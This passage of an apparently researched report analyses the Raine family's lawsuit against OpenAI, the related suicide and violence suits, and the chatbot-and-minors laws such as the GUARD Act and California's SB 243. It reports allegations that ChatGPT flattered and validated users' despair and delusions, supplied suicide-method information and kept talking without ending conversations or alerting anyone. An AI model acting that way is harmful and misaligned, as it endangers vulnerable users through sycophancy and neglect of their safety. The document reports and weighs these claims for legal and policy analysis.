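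OpenAI has also invoked a clause limiting its liability, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. This looks like its weakest defence, because minors in California can generally disown contracts they have made, and a company cannot use a contract to escape liability for fraud or deliberate injury.

Section 230 shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. It protects a forum when one member's post harms another, but no other user wrote the replies Adam read. OpenAI might argue that ChatGPT builds its answers from users' prompts and other people's writing. But under the statute, anyone responsible even "in part" for creating content is a provider of that content. A reply about Adam's relationship with his brother is hard to describe as something OpenAI merely passed along.

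### Product, service or speech

OpenAI argues in court filings that ChatGPT is a service, according to The San Francisco Focal. If the court agrees, the strict liability claims would probably fail, leaving the Raines with the negligence claims, which require them to prove carelessness.

The argument is somewhat persuasive, because ChatGPT writes a different answer for each person, as an adviser would. But OpenAI distributes the same software to hundreds of millions of people and chooses features such as memory before any of them uses it. The complaint hedges by calling GPT-4o a "product and/or product-like software".

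The Raines can point to *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case over the suicide of Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old who had used Character.AI. In May 2025 the federal judge let product liability claims proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, not the ideas expressed in it, and declined to hold at that early stage that its output was protected speech. This is a narrower decision than the headline of *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) suggests. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on either question. The trial judge's decision does not bind a California court.

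If a California judge made the same distinction, the Raines would do better with their allegations about memory, sycophancy and missing alerts than with those about particular sentences. But the distinction is hard to maintain, because a chatbot's design affects users mainly through the sentences it produces.

OpenAI has raised a free-speech defence in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The plaintiff, whose husband died in the shooting, argues that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. This defence is hard to combine with one under Section 230, which covers only content provided by someone else and so would not apply if ChatGPT's output is OpenAI's own speech. OpenAI could avoid the conflict by relying on users' right to receive information. Defendants may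 also argue inconsistent positions in the alternative, but OpenAI is unlikely to win on both defences.

### The suits that followed

| Filed | Plaintiff | Alleged harm | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Matthew and Maria Raine | Son's suicide at 16 | Coordinated in San Francisco |
| November 2025 | Seven users or their families | Four suicides; psychological harm to three adults | Coordinated |
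| December 2025 | Estate of Suzanne Adams | Killing by her son, who then killed himself | Coordinated |
| April 2026 | Tumbler Ridge families (seven suits) | Deaths and injuries in a school shooting | Federal court |
| May 2026 | Paul Hebert | Psychological harm | San Francisco court |
| June 2026 | State of Florida | Harms similar to those in the October state suits | State court |
| July 2026 | Man with bipolar disorder | Suicide attempt | San Francisco court |
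| October 2026 | Charbel Habib | Son's suicide at 15 | Coordinated |
| October 2026 | Eight state attorneys general | False safety claims; misuse of children's data | Eight state courts |

The seven suits filed in November 2025 accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative, Fortune (2025) reported. The four people who died were 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Three of them were adults, so if the allegations are right, protections for teenagers would address only part of the problem.

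The December suit raises a different difficulty for OpenAI. The alleged victim, Suzanne Adams, was not the user, so OpenAI can hardly argue that she misused ChatGPT. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her when she was 83, and ChatGPT had allegedly intensified his paranoid delusions. Fortune (2025) reported that her estate also sued Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner.

Soelberg's own estate sued separately in federal court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause that case in April 2026. The ruling concerned the overlap with the California proceedings, so it does not indicate whether ChatGPT caused either death.

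The Tumbler Ridge suits, over a shooting in British Columbia in February 2026, allege more strongly than *Raine* does that OpenAI had notice of the danger. Edelson PC (2026), the law firm that represents both the Raines and these families, writes that OpenAI's software flagged the shooter's account eight months before the attack. The firm alleges that human reviewers then urged the company to tell the police and that its leaders overruled them. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not alert the police, and Altman apologised. In the Florida State case, by contrast, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

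The individual suits of mid-2026 are more varied. Hebert alleges that OpenAI ignored four notifications about suicide that he sent in 2025 (Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm*). A Canadian mother sued over her daughter's suicide (Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*). The plaintiff with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*). A Florida pastor alleges that bad medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

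On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states' main charge is that the company called its products safe when they were harmful. The states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. A state that argues deception can focus on what OpenAI knew and what it told the public, without having to prove what caused one person's death. Bernard and Hendrix compare the claims to those that states brought against Meta, which settled in August 2026. That settlement shows that such suits can put pressure on a company, but it does not decide whether a chatbot is a product.

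Charbel Habib, from Lebanon, sued the same day over the death of his son Mathias in April 2026. Habib alleges that ChatGPT introduced dark philosophical ideas unprompted after Mathias mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius. He also alleges that when the boy later expressed suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. Mathias died about two months after OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. If the allegations are true, retiring that model did not end such failures, though one case is not enough to tell whether newer models fail less often.

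### Where *Raine* stands

The November plaintiffs asked for one San Francisco judge to handle their cases and *Raine* together. OpenAI supported the request, but Matthew Raine and First County Bank, which brought the Adams suit, opposed it, perhaps because coordination could slow the first case filed. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, lists twelve cases and omits a thirteenth because the court had no evidence of proper notice. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports thirteen, probably including the omitted case.

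Coordination lets the plaintiffs share evidence and argue common legal questions once, but each family must still prove its own case. Murphy's order also paused any challenge to the legal sufficiency of the complaints until a coordination judge took over.

The judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in August 2026 and warned them to avoid "undue disagreement or delay", according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By December he had 33 cases. As of early December, there appears to be no ruling on whether the Raines' claims are legally sufficient, no trial date and no settlement.

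### What the number of suits can prove

If the quoted chats are genuine, the suits are good evidence that ChatGPT repeatedly validated despair or delusion in long conversations with different people. The lawyers' descriptions of those chats are less independent than the chats themselves. Different law firms wrote the Raines' amended complaint and the November plaintiffs' request for coordination, but both describe "a persistent memory that stockpiled intimate personal details" and then list the same other features. The eight state suits also share lawyers and long identical passages, so a paragraph repeated in all eight is little more evidence than the same paragraph in one.

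Each suit also put OpenAI on notice, but only from the date it was filed. A complaint from November 2025 cannot show what the company knew when Adam died that April. Notice is much more relevant to the Habib case, because OpenAI had been defending *Raine* for more than seven months when Mathias died.

These lawsuits do not show how often harm occurs. Edelson PC invites potential clients to request a free review and is paid only if they win, so it has reason to choose people with serious injuries and damaging transcripts. Other cases may never reach a lawyer, because a family cannot unlock a phone or does not think to look at ChatGPT. Thirty-three cases could therefore be a large or a small share of the total. The other families' chats also cannot establish what Adam would have done without ChatGPT. OpenAI's internal records could at least show how often such conversations happen and how the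 company responds, and the coordinated plaintiffs can seek those records together.

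## The GUARD Act and state laws on chatbots and minors

*Raine* has no trial date yet, and legislators have meanwhile been writing rules for chatbots and minors. Supporters of these rules often point to bereaved parents, and Matthew Raine is one of the best known. But some of the bills predate his lawsuit, and families suing Character.AI had raised similar concerns before him. A bill's date, its sponsors' statements and its wording give some idea of how much Adam's case influenced it.

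### What Matthew Raine asked Congress for

Raine testified on 16 September 2025, three weeks after filing suit, before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. His one request was that OpenAI guarantee ChatGPT's safety or withdraw GPT-4o immediately. He did not ask Congress to ban minors from using chatbots.

He also cited Altman's estimate that 1,500 people a week might discuss suicide with ChatGPT and then kill themselves, and told the senators that OpenAI knows who these people are. Altman calculated that number by multiplying the world's suicides by the rough share of the world's population that uses ChatGPT, so it gives a sense of scale but does not show that OpenAI had identified anyone.

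Two mothers testified alongside him: Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, and a woman using the name "Jane Doe" (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). Both had complaints about Character.AI (for Jane Doe, see Hawley's office, *ICYMI*, 2025), so only his family was there because of ChatGPT.

Two days later, Hawley demanded documents about chatbot policies from OpenAI, Character.AI, Google, Meta and Snap. According to *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), his letters cited the testimony of several parents. The hearing clearly prompted those letters, but Hawley had already begun investigating Meta in mid-August, before the Raines sued. He opened that investigation after Reuters reported that the company's internal rules let chatbots have "sensual" conversations with children.

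Raine's *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to two senators that October, went further than his testimony. He wrote that ChatGPT should not discuss self-harm with minors at all. He wanted Congress to question Altman, require safety testing, enforce transparency and penalise companies that endanger children. When Senator Cory Booker asked how a system for notifying parents should work, Raine did not propose one. He told Senator Adam Schiff that shifting responsibility to parents was "offensive, and it's ineffective". His lawsuit does ask for parental controls and alerts, so he presumably regards them as a minimum.

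### The GUARD Act

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act on 28 October 2025, six weeks after the hearing. Bereaved parents attended the announcement. In *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025), the sponsors refer repeatedly to suicide and self-harm, but they name no family there or in the bill's findings. Given the timing, the hearing probably helped produce the bill. It is harder to tell how much of that was due to Raine, the two mothers, or the reports about Meta.

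The *GUARD Act* (2025) distinguishes between AI chatbots and AI companions. An AI chatbot is software that accepts open-ended input and generates responses its makers have not fully determined in advance, unless it serves only a narrow purpose. An AI companion is a chatbot that simulates a relationship or emotional interaction. Companies would have to keep minors from using AI companions, while most of the disclosure rules would apply to every chatbot.

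The Judiciary Committee replaced the whole text before approving the bill, and made several changes that matter for a case like Adam's:

| Provision | October 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI companion | Designed to "encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy | Simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, through signs of attachment, users' emotional disclosures or a persona |
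| Age checks | All AI chatbots | AI companions only |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start of each conversation |
| Suicide offence | Chatbot "encourages, promotes, or coerces" suicide, at any age | Chatbot "solicits, induces, or coerces" minors to commit suicide |
| Maximum penalty | $100,000 | $250,000 |

Under the May version, a company could check age with an identity document, a bank or credit-card account, or an app-store account whose owner has already shown identification. It could also use another commercially reasonable method, but asking users to type in a birth date would not be enough. Companies would have to freeze existing companion accounts until users proved they were adults, and repeat the check periodically. The US Attorney General could seek the civil penalties and state attorneys general could ask courts to stop violations,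 but the bill would give families no new right to sue.

### How the bill would have applied to Adam

ChatGPT is an AI chatbot under either version. If the law had been in force in September 2024, OpenAI would have had to tell Adam at the start of each conversation that ChatGPT was not human and did not provide psychological services. Under the first version, OpenAI would also have had to repeat the notice that ChatGPT was not human about seven times a day by March, when he was averaging 3.7 hours of daily use. These notices probably would not have changed much, because nothing in the quoted chats suggests he mistook ChatGPT for a person.

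It is less clear whether ChatGPT was also an AI companion. The May definition includes chatbots that simulate emotional interaction and engage with "emotional disclosures from the user". Answering Adam's questions about geometry and Spanish verbs would not meet that definition, but from late autumn he was also telling ChatGPT about his loneliness. By the time ChatGPT called itself "still your friend", it was showing the kind of attachment the definition describes. OpenAI could argue that a general-purpose assistant does not simulate a relationship, but ChatGPT's memory feature and OpenAI's instruction that it stay in conversations with people in distress would make that hard to defend.

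The text is ambiguous about when the ban would have applied to Adam. If the definition classifies ChatGPT by how it behaves with users in general, OpenAI would have had to check Adam's age when he opened his account and turn him away, before he asked for any help with homework. But the definition refers to attachment "directed toward the user", so it could instead depend on how ChatGPT behaves with a particular user. The ban would then have applied only after Adam began to confide in it, and OpenAI would have had to notice the change.

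OpenAI might avoid the ban by building a version for minors that answers schoolwork questions and does not engage with emotional disclosures. The company would still have to decide what that version should do when a teenager mentions suicide, and clinicians already disagree with OpenAI's rules on that question.

The bill would offer little further protection to a sixteen-year-old who got past the age check. It would not require companies to alert parents, give a crisis line or end a dangerous conversation. The criminal offence would apply only if OpenAI made ChatGPT available knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that the chatbot solicits, induces or coerces minors to commit suicide. The committee more than doubled the fine, but it also deleted the word "encourages", which made a case like Adam's harder to prosecute. The Raines allege that ChatGPT validated their son's thoughts, which fits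 "encourages" better than any of the three remaining verbs. ChatGPT also allegedly gave him information on methods, but that may not count as inducing suicide.

The GUARD Act includes little of what Raine requested. It sets penalties, but it doesn't require safety testing or give anyone the power to withdraw an unsafe model. The ban on minors using AI companions was the senators' idea.

### Progress in Congress

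The committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). On the same day, Representatives Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced a House version (*Congressman Blake Moore Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots*, 2026). It went to the Judiciary Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee. As of early December, neither chamber appears to have held a floor vote. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

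Other proposals are competing for the same legislative time. In June 2026 the House passed its own package on children's online safety by 267 votes to 117, but without the duty of care that senators consider essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). A Senate committee responded in August with four proposals, some of them covering chatbots (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). Hawley and Senator Richard Durbin also got a child-safety measure into the Senate's annual defence bill. According to Mollenkamp (2026) in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, that measure addresses online sexual exploitation and would not regulate AI companions.

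Schiff and the Utah Republican John Curtis introduced the SAFE KIDS Act in June 2026. The bill may be linked to Raine, whom Schiff had questioned in writing. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes its aims as child safety, privacy and "parental empowerment". Raine had told Schiff that parents could not be expected to make ChatGPT safe, so the bill reflects, at most, his concerns and some of his preferred remedies.

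### California before and after the lawsuit

State senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, California's first companion-chatbot law, in January 2025, before Adam's death and the lawsuit. Megan Garcia campaigned for it. The bill passed the state Senate in June, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October, seven weeks after the Raines sued. The suit may have helped it through its final votes by giving legislators a recent Californian death to consider.

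California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, which probably includes ChatGPT. Companies must have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, including referrals to crisis services. If they know a user is a minor, they must also send a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that the user should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

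These duties might have made little difference to Adam. OpenAI says ChatGPT already directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and at his March average he would have seen roughly one break reminder a day. From July 2027, companies must also report how many crisis referrals they make. OpenAI relies on the same type of count in *Raine*, and neither count includes what the chatbot did after each referral.

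Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a stricter bill, AB 1064, in February 2025, also before the lawsuit. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* explains that companies would have had to show their companion chatbots met basic safety requirements before offering them to minors. The bill would have barred companions that were foreseeably capable of encouraging a child to self-harm. This is close to the guarantee Raine had asked the Senate for, but no company can currently promise that a chatbot will never fail. Newsom vetoed the bill on the day he signed SB 243, writing that it might lead to a total ban on minors using such products.

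OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed AB 1064, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*. OpenAI and Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that sponsored the bill, then planned rival ballot measures. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's measure mostly repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's would have banned children from some AI systems. On 9 January 2026, the two organizations merged their measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, a proposed amendment to the state constitution.

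In its announcement, Common Sense Media (2026) listed age checks, parental controls, a ban on advertising aimed at children and limits on chatbots that foster emotional dependency. Other child-safety groups called the protections insufficient, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. OpenAI's support for limits on emotional dependency was a notable change, since the Raines had accused it months earlier of designing for that dependency. The company also had a practical reason to help write rules it might otherwise have had to campaign against, and its support is not an admission about GPT-4o.

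California also enacted more rules of its own, and on 10 September 2026 Newsom signed 13 laws on children and technology. *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (Wiener, 2026) describes "horror stories" behind some of them. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that one measure limits chatbot sessions. Such a limit addresses the tendency of safeguards to weaken in long conversations, but it would do less for a teenager who returns every night to a chatbot that retains details from earlier chats.

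### New York, the Federal Trade Commission and other states

New York shows that states would have regulated companion chatbots without *Raine*. It enacted its law in May 2025, more than three months before the suit. The law requires companies to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and remind them every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243 imposes very similar duties.

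The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection law, opened its inquiry on 11 September 2025. It ordered OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, Instagram, Snap, xAI and the maker of Character.AI to explain how they test chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The inquiry began 16 days after the Raines sued, but also less than a month after the Reuters report on Meta and almost a year after similar lawsuits against Character.AI began. The commission used its power to study companies without accusing them of breaking the law, so the inquiry is not evidence for the Raines' claims.

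State legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). *Raine* did not prompt all of them. For example, NPR's *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) features Cynthia Montoya, a Colorado mother whose thirteen-year-old daughter died by suicide within a year of starting to use chatbots. Her family sued Character.AI.

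*Raine* stands out more for the kind of product it concerns. Character.AI offers characters to talk to, whereas Adam's parents thought he was using ChatGPT as a study aid. A law limited to apps sold as companions would cover Character.AI but could miss ChatGPT. McQue reports that technology companies are pressing states to exempt some of their key products, so which products the bills cover may matter more than the number of bills.

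Congress could also override state laws. The GUARD Act would preserve state laws that are at least as protective, but a Senate draft reported in September 2026 would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Unless that draft made an exception for child safety, it could remove protections already in force.

### Objections to bans and age checks

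A company cannot exclude minors without checking adults' ages too. The GUARD Act would require users of AI companions to prove their age repeatedly, with identity documents, biometric data or financial information, according to The Record. The sponsors' May version drops the checks for ordinary chatbots. It also requires companies to collect as little data as possible, keep it no longer than necessary and never sell it. Adults in distress may still be less willing to confide in a service that has their identity document.

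The free-speech objection is probably the bigger threat to the bill in court. The think tank ITIF, which receives funding from technology companies, argues in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) that the bill infringes on free speech. The sponsors seem to have anticipated this objection, since their findings call protecting children from AI companions "a compelling governmental interest", the phrase courts use when deciding whether a restriction on speech is justified. A restriction must also be narrow, and a ban covering every minor and every emotional conversation may be too broad. The Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornographic websites in 2025, but that case involved material that states may already keep from minors.

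ITIF also argues that companions can help teenagers as tutors, coaches and even therapists. Civil liberties groups and privacy advocates object that the bill's broad wording could keep children from using chatbots for homework help, The Record reports. The digital-rights group EFF objects that parents could not consent to their child's use and that users could not appeal a mistaken age estimate. According to ITIF, Hawley replies that the bill does not ban children from chatbots. That is true of a chatbot that only helps with homework, but it may not be true of ChatGPT if the bill's definition of a companion includes it.

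Another sponsor, Senator Chris Murphy, argues that AI companions make teenagers lonelier, and says nearly 70% of them use chatbots as a substitute for friendship. That figure looks too high, because in a 2025 Common Sense Media survey, 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion at least once, but only about a third used one for social interaction or relationships. Adam's case does not show whether such use helps or harms most teenagers.

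Ambrose prefers parental controls, transparency and targeted safeguards to bans. These measures would preserve more of the benefits, and parental alerts are closer than an age ban to what the Raines have asked the court to order. But voluntary controls help only the families that switch them on, and compulsory controls are open to the objection that they impose a single approach on all parents. Mullin (2026) makes this objection to another federal bill in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*.
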